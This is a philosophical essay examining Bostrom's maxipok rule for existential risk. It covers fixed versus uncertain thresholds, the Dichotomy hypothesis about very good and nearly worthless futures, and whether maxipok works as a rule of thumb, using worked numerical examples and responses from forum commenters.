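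Uncertainty over a narrower range has much less effect. If *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, any future worth less than 0.4 is certainly a catastrophe and any future worth more than 0.6 is certainly OK. The table compares risking extinction for a chance at a future worth 1 with accepting a guaranteed future of lower value. Each cell gives the probability of an OK outcome from taking the risk, then from accepting the guaranteed future.

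| Choice | Better option by expected value | *T* is 0.5 | *T* is between 0.4 and 0.6 | *T* is between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, or a certain 0.95 | Run the risk | 0.99, 1 (wrong) | 0.99, 1 (wrong) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| 60% risk, or a certain 0.45 | Certain future | 0.40, 0 (wrong) | 0.40, 0.25 (wrong) | 0.40, 0.45 |
| 60% risk, or a certain 0.49 | Certain future | 0.40, 0 (wrong) | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.49 |

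The narrow range corrects only the last case, where the certain future is worth just under 0.5. Followers of the rule would still take terrible gambles. For example, they would give up a certain future worth 0.45 for a 40 percent chance of one worth 0.55 and a 60 percent chance of extinction. They would do so because the gamble raises the probability of an OK outcome from 25 to 30 percent, even though it lowers expected value from 0.45 to 0.22.

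Followers of the rule vote against the Strong World Government only if they give more than a 1 percent probability to a threshold above 0.95, which would make losing a twentieth of the future's value "drastic". Someone unsure only whether the threshold is 0.1 or 0.5, the figures that match Greaves's two readings, gives no probability to a threshold that high and votes in favor.

Followers of the rule may be unsure enough about the threshold to get this case right and still depart from expected value maximization in others. If low thresholds are likelier than high ones, *F*(*v*) might be the square root of *v*. Followers would then reject the world government, since √0.95 is about 0.975 and the alternative offers 0.99. But they would also accept a certain future worth 0.25 to avoid a 60 percent risk of extinction, because √0.25 is 0.5 and the alternative offers 0.4. Someone who thinks people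 should be cautious with the value of the future may welcome that choice, although it lowers expected value from 0.40 to 0.25.

### Targets in place of utilities

The same connection exists in decision theory. Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his 1954 axioms for rational choice under uncertainty chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) prove that such a person also chooses as if maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain target, so nobody could tell from the choices which one the person was maximizing.

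Their proof reverses the derivation above. They rescale the person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Since utility also rises as outcomes improve, the rescaled utility has all the properties of a cumulative distribution, so they can construct an uncertain target that has this distribution and is independent of the outcomes.

Bordley and LiCalzi also point out that utilities are already probabilities. A future has a utility of 0.95 for people who would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of the worst, which is extinction if no future is worse. Bordley and LiCalzi consider the choice between the language of utilities and the language of targets a matter of convenience. How maxipok differs from expected value maximization therefore depends on what its followers believe about the threshold, not on the words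 "maximize the probability of an OK outcome."

A group can maximize expected value even if none of its members does. Imagine a hundred delegates deciding whether to form the Strong World Government, with fixed thresholds that run evenly from 0.01 to 1.00. Ninety-five of them regard a future worth 0.95 as OK, so if each follows maxipok, the government wins by 95 votes to 5. If they instead average their probabilities of an OK outcome, a common way of pooling opinions, the average is 95 percent with the government and 99 percent without it, so they reject it.

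The equivalence fails if the threshold depends on how things turn out. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who wants a higher return when inflation is high. People might similarly demand more of the future if humanity can settle other stars than if it can't. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and the threshold is 0.8 if settlement is possible and 0.4 if it isn't. Policy A leads to a future worth 0.6 if settlement is possible and 0.3 if it isn't, while policy B leads to 0.3 if settlement is possible and 0.6 if it isn't. Both have an expected value of 0.45, but policy A has no chance of an OK outcome and policy B has a 50 percent chance. No utility function that depends only on *v* can rank B above A, because the two policies offer the same values with the same probabilities.

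Outcomes with several attributes cause a different difficulty. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions over several attributes can't be restated in terms of targets. People who care about both freedom and well-being, and don't combine them into a single number, may therefore have preferences that no uncertain standard of "OK" can express.

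### What followers have to know before they choose

With a fixed threshold, followers of maxipok can reach a verdict without calculating expected value, so the complaint that they can't is too strong. They need to know only the probability of each future and which side of the threshold it falls on. Suppose a surveillance program would cut the risk of extinction from 40 to 5 percent but reduce the value of the surviving future from 1 to something between 0.6 and 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, followers can accept the program at once, since the whole range lies above it. Someone who compares expected values needs a more precise estimate, because the expected value is 0.60 without the program and could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.855 with it.

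This shortcut can lead followers to choose the option with lower expected value. If the program reduced the risk only from 10 to 5 percent, they would again accept it without further study, even though its expected value would be at most 0.855, compared with 0.90 for refusing it.

The complaint has more force against Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition, which requires people to estimate expected value before and after an event to tell whether it is an existential catastrophe. A commenter on their paper expects to need this definition only rarely, and finds the concept of extinction useful as a concrete alternative. That is reasonable for everyday discussion, but the concept of extinction helps less with the counterexamples to maxipok, which mostly concern futures in which humanity survives.

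The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* adds that people need expected value estimates to set priorities even after classifying the dangers. Some events are much more likely than others to happen, to lead to extinction if they happen, or to be preventable. Followers of maxipok can handle these differences using probabilities alone, but only because they treat every catastrophe as equally bad.

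### Whether maxipok is true by definition

Bostrom denies that maxipok is true by definition. In his view, calling an event an existential catastrophe doesn't settle whether it is bad, or whether people should try to make it less likely. An existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. If the term simply meant an outcome that people ought to prevent above all else, maxipok would be trivial, because the duty to prevent such an outcome would follow from the definition.

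Bostrom's definition supports this for extinction. It counts all premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even where some theory of value judges it relatively benign. He would even like humanity to acquire the means to end its own existence, for the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favored a quick end.

Reducing existential risk can be wrong. Suppose humanity has a 99 percent chance of a permanent future worth −5 and a 1 percent chance of escaping to a future worth 1. The expected value is −4.94, so painless extinction, at 0, would be much better. But a follower of maxipok must reject extinction, because it would lower the probability of an OK outcome from 1 percent to 0. This verdict may be badly mistaken, which would be impossible if maxipok were true by definition.

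Flawed realization is a harder case for Bostrom because he builds a value judgment into it. By definition, a "dismally" flawed future falls far short of what humanity could have had, but it could still be good. A small part of an astronomically valuable future could contain more good than all of human history so far. Accepting a flawed future can also be better than taking a large risk to avoid it, since a certain future worth 0.05 is better than a 97 percent risk of extinction.

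Bostrom compares the concept to "democracy" and "efficient labor market". People may need value judgments to classify difficult cases, but not to see that a jar of sterile pebbles is neither. He also writes that the right decision "simplifies to" following maxipok only "given certain assumptions", and a rule that was true by definition would need no assumptions about the world.

His answer works only if the threshold is fixed. A defender could instead call the Strong World Government's future a catastrophe when the risk of extinction is 1 percent and an OK outcome when it is 60 percent, since the right threshold depends on that risk. But someone who reclassified futures until every verdict was right could no longer call any existential catastrophe beneficial, because an extinction that was better than the alternative would have to count as OK.

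Defenders of maxipok therefore have to say which version they mean. With a fixed threshold, the rule differs from expected value maximization, but people who follow it will sometimes choose the worse option. The fully graded version avoids those mistakes because it is the same as expected value maximization. A defender can't use the fixed threshold to answer the charge that the rule is empty and then switch to the graded version to answer a counterexample.

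## Whether likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless

A fixed threshold causes problems mainly when people can bring about futures of intermediate value. If every achievable future were worth nearly 0 or nearly 1, followers of maxipok could set the threshold at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and get the same verdicts. They could leave "drastic" vague, and they would only have to know whether a future was very good or nearly worthless. Whether futures divide this way depends on which ones are likely, so redefining terms can't settle it.

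In 2013, Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into two kinds. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and define it as the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal" across possible futures, whatever people do. That is, the distribution has one peak at low or near-zero value and another at some high value, with little probability in between.

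The clause "whatever people do" is essential. Before the vote on the Strong World Government, humanity's future is worth either 0 or 1, a perfect dichotomy, but forming the government adds a possible future worth 0.95. A defender who relies on Dichotomy must either deny that anyone could face such a choice or count 0.95 as part of the high cluster, which makes the cluster wide enough to obscure the mistake.

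### How narrow the clusters have to be

Followers of maxipok consider only an action's existential impact, (*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b*, which was +0.01 for the Strong World Government. They ignore its trajectory impact, *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*), which was −0.05. If catastrophes are worth 0, the two add up to the action's total gain over the baseline, *PₓKₓ* − *P_bK_b*. The rule is therefore safe if trajectory impact is always small by comparison.

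Dichotomy limits trajectory impact. Suppose failures are worth between 0 and *ε*, and successes between 1 − *δ* and 1. Then *Kₓ* and *K_b*, the average values of the future if people avoid catastrophe, must both lie between 1 − *δ* and 1, so they can differ by at most *δ*.

1. If followers of maxipok choose option A over option B, A's probability of success, *p_A*, is at least as high as B's, *p_B*.
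2. A is worth least if all its failures are worth 0 and all its successes 1 − *δ*, which gives *p_A*(1 − *δ*). B is worth most if its failures are worth *ε* and its successes 1, which gives *p_B* + (1 − *p_B*)*ε*.
3. The most that followers can lose is the difference, (1 − *p_B*)*ε* + *p_Aδ* − (*p_A* − *p_B*). Neither probability exceeds 1 and the last bracket is never negative, so the loss is at most *ε* + *δ*.

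(The exact limit is lower. The loss is largest when both options have the same probability of success *p*, and it is then (1 − *p*)*ε* + *pδ*, which never exceeds the larger of *ε* and *δ*.)

If both clusters are 0.02 wide, followers of maxipok can lose at most 0.04 by the simple bound and 0.02 by the exact one. That is far less than the 0.49 they could lose with a threshold of 0.5 when the risk of extinction was 1 percent. But most available actions also make small differences. For example, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points adds at most 0.001, a twentieth of the width of either cluster.

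Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving into a future worth 0.98. A safety project that raises the chance to 90.1 percent adds 0.00098 to expected value. A reform that raises the value of the surviving future to 0.985, while keeping it within the high cluster, adds 0.0045, more than four times as much. Followers of maxipok would still choose the safety project. That choice would be right regardless of the reform's effect within the cluster only if both clusters were narrower than about 0.001, the change in survival probability at stake.

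*Beyond Existential Risk* derives maxipok from Dichotomy using two assumptions that it calls fairly innocuous: that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the difference between clusters. The argument needs a strong reading of the first assumption. The clusters differ in value by nearly 1, but people can only make the better cluster slightly more probable, and the expected gain from doing so may be no larger than the gain from a sure improvement within the cluster.

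A defender can reply that large improvements within a cluster are uncertain too. A reform with a 0.1 percent chance of lifting the future from 0.98 to 1 would add about 0.00002 in expectation, roughly a fiftieth of what the safety project adds. When clusters are this narrow, a reform must be about fifty times as likely to succeed as the safety project to add as much expected value.

All of this assumes that no future is worse than extinction. If failures can be worth as little as −5, the low cluster is more than 5 wide, and a limit on losses of that size does not protect anyone.

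### Whether surviving civilizations would converge

Bostrom offered one reason to expect two clusters. Extinction is clearly at the bottom, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would "asymptote to the optimal track", or come ever closer to the best course. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean, for example, that any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which leaves nothing suspended halfway. An object that comes close enough goes into orbit or crashes, and any other object escapes.

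Even if Bostrom were right that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, the Strong World Government would still be a counterexample to maxipok. If the very good futures range in value from 0.9 to 1, a future worth 0.95 is in the middle of that range. Maxipok's followers would vote for the government and lose 0.04, just as before.

In an extreme version of the idea, almost every surviving civilization ends up as the same sort of society, perhaps because people discover what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes them all in one direction. That society need not be ideal. If every surviving civilization ended up with a value between 0.58 and 0.60, the high cluster would be as narrow as one between 0.98 and 1, though the threshold would have to be below 0.58.

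MacAskill and Assadi object that a single immortal dictator might hold all power. Society would then depend on the dictator's preferences, with no competitors left to select against them. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral knowledge were irresistibly motivating, a dictator who wanted to keep their present aims could avoid hearing the arguments. Even without a dictator, people might follow self-interest or ideology, or be constrained by earlier decisions. They would probably also understand cultural evolution well enough to coordinate against it.

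A defender might appeal to the enormous wealth of future people. Economists call a person's utility quasilinear when it has the form *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *f* levels off and *g* keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. Suppose someone's utility is ln(*x*) + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goals. An extra unit spent on themselves adds 1/*x*, while an extra unit spent on moral goals always adds 0.001. They therefore spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral goals. Someone with 2,000 units splits them evenly, but someone with a million spends 99.9 percent on moral goals. If future people had this kind of utility, a rich enough civilization would spend almost all its resources on moral goals, even if its members' moral concern were weak.

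This argument shows that resources will go to whatever people always want more of, which need not be what is good. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Many might each want to be the richest person alive. Any one of them would be satisfied once ahead of the rest, but together they would compete without limit. People with sincere moral aims could also be mistaken about what is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a civilization that builds endless temples to its favored god.

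A commenter on Forethought's summary of the paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 20, 2026, tried to repair the argument from moral concern. The commenter argued that someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows will keep disagreeing however much they learn, but people who want to do whatever is right, and are unsure what that is, can pool their evidence. Theorems about rational agreement suggest that their opinions will then converge. If such people shaped most futures, those futures would be similar whether or not the shared opinion was correct.

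The repair only partly works. The best-known theorems of this kind assume that people start with the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and moral disagreement gives some reason to doubt that they do. The theorems also don't apply to a dictator who doesn't want to do what is right. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people will come to want what is good, whatever that is. It rejects two grounds for optimism, the extent of current moral agreement and the record of moral progress.

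Convergence might also lead somewhere bad. MacAskill has speculated in a forum comment that future minds could enter states that strongly perpetuate themselves, as compulsions do in humans, and never leave. Civilizations that drifted this way would resemble one another but miss most of the value they could have had, so survival would not guarantee an OK outcome.

### A low ceiling on value

Convergence is unnecessary if almost any decent future is nearly as good as the best one. That could be true if value has a low upper limit, as in the theory under which the Earth-bound future scored about 0.99.

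MacAskill and Assadi make the idea attractive by describing a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. They have many cultures to choose from, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi say that, by their own common-sense intuitions, it would not be worth taking a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction to replace this future with a better one, however good.

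That intuition supports much less than Dichotomy requires. Someone who refuses a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of the best future need only think that Common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. To place it at 0.98 or above, they would also have to refuse a gamble with a 98 percent chance of the best future and a 2 percent chance of extinction. Some people would refuse that gamble too, but the intuition against it is weaker.

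A ceiling on value also helps with a problem about tiny probabilities. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who values each unit of it equally should pay any price to play. Someone who places a ceiling on the prize's value would pay only up to some finite price.

But a ceiling on value produces these two clusters only if value levels off at the right number of lives. Suppose a history with *n* good lives has value *n* / (*n* + *k*). About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, so for extinction today to fall in a low cluster 0.02 wide, *k* must be at least about 5 × 10¹². For an Earth-bound future of 10¹⁶ lives to fall in a high cluster of the same width, *k* can be at most about 2 × 10¹⁴. If *k* is below this range, humanity has already achieved too much for extinction to be a near-total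 loss, and if *k* is above it, a larger civilization would be noticeably better than the Earth-bound one. The existence of a ceiling doesn't explain why *k* should fall within this range.

A theory with a ceiling also implies that human choices add little value if other civilizations have already brought the universe close to the ceiling. Yet it seems absurd that the number of ancient or alien lives should affect what is best today. This dependence on other lives also undermines Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that human-originating life makes. Suppose *k* is 10¹⁴ and aliens have already had 10²⁰ good lives. Adding 10¹⁶ human lives then raises the total value only slightly, and adding twice as many raises it by almost exactly twice as much. The difference that human-originating life makes therefore no longer levels off as more lives are added.

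Suffering raises a further difficulty, because there may be no limit to how bad a future can be, even if goodness is limited. Bad futures would then not cluster around any particular value, and preventing the worst of them could matter more than anything else.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if Common-sense utopia is near the ceiling on value, a universe devoted entirely to producing suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, because about 10²² star systems are within reach. A probability of one in 10²² for such an outcome would then cancel all the expected good of survival. At any higher probability, extinction would be better in expectation than survival, and following maxipok would mean preventing the better outcome. A defender who adopts a low ceiling to support maxipok therefore also needs a floor on how bad the future can be, or near certainty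 that nobody will ever create such a universe.

### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

The third argument for Dichotomy, which doesn't require convergence or a ceiling, is that the best way of using matter and energy may produce thousands of times more value than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis Extremity of the Best and the ideal product "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, for instance, valorium would be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. Under this hypothesis, civilization has an enormously good future if it makes valorium and achieves comparatively little if it makes something else.

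Their exact version of Extremity of the Best considers how resources are likely to be used if humanity doesn't soon die out, and compares the value per unit of resources in two groups of uses. The first group contains uses at least 90 percent as efficient as the best. The second contains all uses with positive value that fall more than 10 percent below the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the second group's average is less than a thousandth of the first's. If an all-valorium future is worth 1, a future made up of uses from the second group would on average be worth less than 0.001.

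The hypothesis is about the futures people are likely to make, so it is a mistake to argue for it on the grounds that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, but General Motors still builds working cars.

We can't learn much from reflection alone about how value is distributed across those likely uses of energy. Some will have negative value, which rules out several standard distributions with a long upper tail. Physics limits what a unit of energy can do. Some people will aim for the best possible use, and probably a few will aim for the worst. Even if the distribution has a long upper tail, the best use may not be a thousand times better than the rest, because that depends on exactly how long the tail is.

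Evidence on whether some human experiences are vastly better than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a ratio of two is far from a thousand. Studies of perception suggest smaller differences, since the felt strength of a light or sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if feelings level off within one kind of experience but differ hugely between kinds. For example, holding a newborn could be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than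 twice as good as holding one baby.

People's choices suggest a smaller gap. MacAskill and Assadi compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. If the gamble fails, the ten years are neither good nor bad. In another version, the alternative to the guarantee is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. They find the guarantee intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse. Anyone who agrees seems to believe that the best possible experiences are no more than about a thousand times better than the best people have now.

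These intuitions may reflect a lack of imagination. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so pain evolved to reach greater extremes than joy. Other kinds of minds might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. How to measure the gap is even less clear on theories that value beauty or satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism about the hypothesis, which seems right.

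If nearly all value comes from valorium, likely futures do fall into the two clusters that defenders of maxipok need, but common-sense utopia would probably contain little valorium and so would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival, and survivors have a 10 percent chance of making valorium. The probability of an OK outcome is then 9 percent. Eliminating extinction risk entirely would raise it to 10 percent, while doubling the chance that survivors make valorium would raise it to 18 percent. Followers of maxipok would therefore care much more about what survivors value than about whether anyone survives.

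### Dividing the universe

All three arguments are weaker if no single group decides how the whole future goes. Different groups could permanently hold different parts of space, in rough proportion to their power when they settled them. If only the groups that make valorium produce much value, the future is worth about the share of resources they control, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A wide basin of attraction doesn't prevent this if some groups remain outside it. Individuals might also divide their own wealth between good causes, mistaken causes and themselves.

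People may be able to affect how resources are divided among groups with different values. Suppose survival has a probability of 90 percent, and the groups with the best values will then control 60 percent of resources, making the future worth 0.60. Raising their share to 61 percent adds 0.009 to expected value, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points. But if the threshold for an OK outcome is 0.5, futures worth 0.60 and 0.61 are both OK, so maxipok gives no reason to raise the share.

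Dividing the universe among groups weakens Dichotomy less if value has a low ceiling, because a modest share of the universe might be enough to reach it. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that other groups might use their shares to produce suffering. If badness has no limit, the total value could be anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

A commenter on the forum argues that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy. The total would then be an average over all the territories, and good and bad ones would balance out in much the same way in every future. Avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

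The statistics support the first part of this argument. Suppose each of *n* groups gets an equal share and independently has a 30 percent chance of using it well. The future is worth 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*). With four groups, the standard deviation is about 0.23, so the total is hard to predict. With ten thousand, it is about 0.005, so almost all surviving futures would be worth between 0.29 and 0.31.

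The groups would have to be largely independent, though. They would all descend from one civilization and might inherit its ideas, laws and AI systems. Even if the correlation between their outcomes were only 0.1, the standard deviation would stay above 0.14 no matter how many groups there were.

A predictable total may also be easy to change. A casino can forecast its yearly profit closely because it takes millions of bets, and it can reliably change that profit by altering the odds. Similarly, a reform before the division might raise each group's chance of using its share well from 30 to 33 percent. With ten thousand independent groups, the cluster of likely totals would move from about 0.30 to about 0.33. The commenter expects the average to be hard to influence, which may be true after the groups separate, but Dichotomy has to hold whatever people do before then. The commenter also accepts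 that Dichotomy is less plausible if only a few groups divide the universe.

Another commenter, who finds Extremity of the Best plausible, thinks nearly all the value of the future depends on whether people set up a thorough process for working out what to do with the future, and on how many resources they then use as that process recommends. Whether they set up the process has something like a yes-or-no answer, as Dichotomy requires, but how many resources they use that way is a matter of degree.

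### Being unsure about Dichotomy

Few people can be certain whether civilizations converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. Forethought regards this uncertainty as perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that every future is worth 0 or 1, and spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over values from 0 to 1. They should give a probability of about 19 percent to a future worth between 0.02 and 0.98.

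How confident someone is in Dichotomy can change which project they should choose. Suppose a reform would add 0.009 to expected value if Dichotomy is false and nothing if it is true. For someone 80 percent confident in Dichotomy, the reform is worth 0.0018. A safety project that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth at most 0.001. The safety project is better only if their confidence in Dichotomy is above about 89 percent.

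This reasoning treats the future as equally important whether or not Dichotomy is true. But if the best futures would be far better in a dichotomous world, the possibility that Dichotomy is true should count for more. MacAskill and Assadi examine whether each of the three arguments could support that premise.

The case for convergence would rest on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Perhaps civilizations fail to converge only if moral realism is false, and less is at stake in that case. But people could fail to converge even if moral realism is true, because they may ignore moral truth or bind themselves never to act on it. A forum commenter also doubts that less would be at stake without realism. Some philosophers who reject moral realism still hold that people ought to help the poor, whatever their own attitudes.

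The other two arguments require comparing amounts of value across theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. One method gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. Another equates the distance between the best outcome and zero. Others equate the variance, or the value of some small fixed difference such as a stubbed toe. None of these methods makes the best futures better on a theory with a low ceiling on value than on a theory without one. If Extremity of the Best is true, the variance and small-difference methods make the best futures better on the theory without the low ceiling.

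But those methods can let the least likely hypotheses dominate the expected value. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to the best uses being a thousand times better than ordinary ones, 1 percent to a hundred thousand times and 0.1 percent to ten billion times. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 100, then 1,000, then 10 million, and a still more extreme hypothesis could outweigh all three. Unless probabilities fall as fast as the ratios grow, the expected value of the best use has no finite limit, much like the expected prize in the St. Petersburg game. Someone who reached Dichotomy this way would be basing it on the hypotheses they found least credible.

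### A weaker Dichotomy

Defenders may not need anything as strong as Dichotomy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the 2015 paper on existential hope with Ord, argues in his forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that MacAskill and Assadi chose to attack a very strong form of maxipok and so needed a very strong form of Dichotomy to support it. He finds that form implausible and guesses that Bostrom would not have accepted it either.

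Cotton-Barratt is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that most harmful lock-ins would leave a world less than 10 percent as good. This claim covers only lock-ins whose long-term effects are predictable, and the severe ones would themselves count as existential catastrophes. He stresses "most" and accepts exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

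A simple model shows how strongly this weaker claim could support maxipok. Suppose severe lock-ins leave a future worth 0.05, mild ones leave a future worth 0.95, and every lock-in is equally likely and equally easy to prevent. The table gives the share of total expected loss that comes from mild lock-ins, which maxipok ignores.

| Share of harmful lock-ins that are severe | Share of expected loss from mild lock-ins |
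|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 84% |

Followers of maxipok would miss little even if only half of all harmful lock-ins were severe. The claim is also easier to believe than Dichotomy because it concerns only predictable effects. People can be fairly confident that a permanent slave state would still be bad in a million years, while a slight loss of cultural diversity might have effects that nobody can foresee.

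Estimates of how often people face each kind of lock-in are scarce. In another forum comment, MacAskill puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1 percent. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization above 50 percent, and slightly lower if the effect has to be predictable. If he is right, the extinction-only rule leaves out most of what could go wrong or right. But the larger figure covers both mild changes and drastic ones, such as an AI takeover that leads to a nearly worthless future, so it doesn't show how much maxipok would miss.

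The weaker Dichotomy also covers only changes for the worse, so it doesn't rule out reforms that improve an already good future, such as giving groups with better values a larger share of space.

The lock-ins that people choose are also unlikely to be typical. Few governments would knowingly accept a permanent regime that destroyed 95 percent of the future's value to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, but they might well accept one that seemed to destroy only 5 percent. Mild lock-ins could therefore be common among the bargains that governments seriously consider, even if they are rare among all the ways the future might go wrong. When offered such a bargain, followers of maxipok would vote to make the small loss permanent.

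## Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and the rules proposed in its place

A defender can admit that maxipok gives the wrong answer about the Strong World Government but deny that this matters much, because Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. People keep using rules of thumb that sometimes fail. For example, a clinic may have no better rule than to send every patient with chest pain for a heart test, even though many of them will have indigestion.

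Bostrom's wording gives this defense some support. In 2013 he wrote, "At best, maxipok is a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", that is, one that holds unless something outweighs it. His reason, given in a 2002 paper, is that there are "other moral objectives than preventing terminal global disaster".

But Bostrom also used much stronger language. In *Astronomical Waste* he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he argued that reducing it should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity.

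The two kinds of statement fit together if the "other moral objectives" are things like keeping promises or looking after one's own children. Maxipok would then have limits, but it would apply whenever people set those objectives aside and acted for humanity as a whole. On that reading, the qualification doesn't help with the Strong World Government, because the governments are choosing on behalf of everyone who will ever live. On a more generous reading, a freer future is one of the other objectives, and the governments are allowed to vote no. But they still couldn't tell from Bostrom's qualification how much freedom outweighs a percentage point of extinction risk.

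### Whether a rule of thumb can be false

In his forum comments, Cotton-Barratt objects to the phrase "if Maxipok is false". He argues that a heuristic is neither true nor false, so critics should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have adopted. He says a related claim can be false, namely that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. He calls this claim strong maxipok. He grants that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of it, and he has argued against it himself.

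*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the precise claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any near-best action is also close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure he would have agreed with this claim even when he broadly accepted maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as proof that some exist.

He is right that the precise claim is stricter than a heuristic needs to be. Suppose humanity faces a hundred such decisions, and the best action also does the most to prevent catastrophe in 99 of them. The one exception makes the precise claim false if we read it strictly, but maxipok could still be an excellent guide.

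In another respect, the precise claim is too weak. It is that the best actions are good at preventing catastrophe, but followers of maxipok need the reverse, that the actions best at preventing catastrophe are good overall. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving into a future worth 1. A vaccine program would raise that chance to 95 percent without lasting harm. A surveillance state would raise it to 95.1 percent but reduce the value of that future by 10 percent. The vaccine program is the best action, and it achieves 98 percent of the greatest possible existential impact, so the precise claim holds. Yet followers of maxipok would choose the surveillance state, lowering expected value from 0.90 to about 0.86.

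So people can't decide whether to use maxipok just by determining whether the precise claim is true. Nor can they decide by counting how often its verdicts are right, because some decisions matter far more than others. If maxipok beat a rival rule by 0.0001 in each of 99 decisions but lost by 0.04 in the hundredth, its users would end up about 0.03 behind.

Cotton-Barratt's objection shifts the dispute to a better question, but it doesn't vindicate maxipok. Decisions like the Strong World Government may be rare and still account for much of what the rule gets wrong.

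### Three rules and one decision

To be useful, a heuristic must take less work than a full calculation and give answers that are good enough on average to justify the shortcut. Suppose governments must choose one of four policies against engineered pandemics. A permanent tyranny would be worth 0.05, and the threshold for an OK outcome is 0.5.

| Policy | Risk of extinction | Risk of permanent tyranny | Value of the future otherwise | Chance of an OK outcome | Expected value |
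|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 1 | 90% | 0.900 |
| Open monitoring of laboratories | 6% | 0% | 1 | 94% | 0.940 |
| Permanent charter restricting research | 5% | 0% | 0.96 | 95% | 0.912 |
| World police force | 2% | 10% | 1 | 88% | 0.885 |

Followers of the extinction-only rule choose the police force and do worse than if they had done nothing. Followers of maxipok reject the police force because they count the risk of tyranny, but they choose the charter over open monitoring because it is one percentage point safer. People who estimate expected value directly choose open monitoring.

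The extinction-only rule is the easiest to apply, since it requires only the first column of numbers. Maxipok also requires the risk of tyranny, which is probably the hardest figure in the table to estimate. Maxipok's followers would switch to the police force if they put that risk below 3 percent, and people comparing expected values would switch at about 4.2 percent. Governments that could say only that the risk was somewhere between 1 and 10 percent could not use either method to decide.

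Once followers of maxipok have that figure, they can work out expected value fairly easily. They don't need to know that the charter would reduce the future's value by exactly 4 percent, because open monitoring is better as long as the reduction is more than about 1 percent. In this decision, maxipok saves them little work and lowers expected value by 0.028.

Maxipok does better when people can only guess at the other lasting effects of what they do. Suppose an asteroid defense would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and change nothing else, a gain of 0.0001. An analyst also estimates its effect on the quality of the whole future, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. The analyst will back the defense only about 54 percent of the time, while a follower of maxipok will back it every time. Sensible analysts would give almost no weight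 to such guesses, but they would then in effect be following maxipok.

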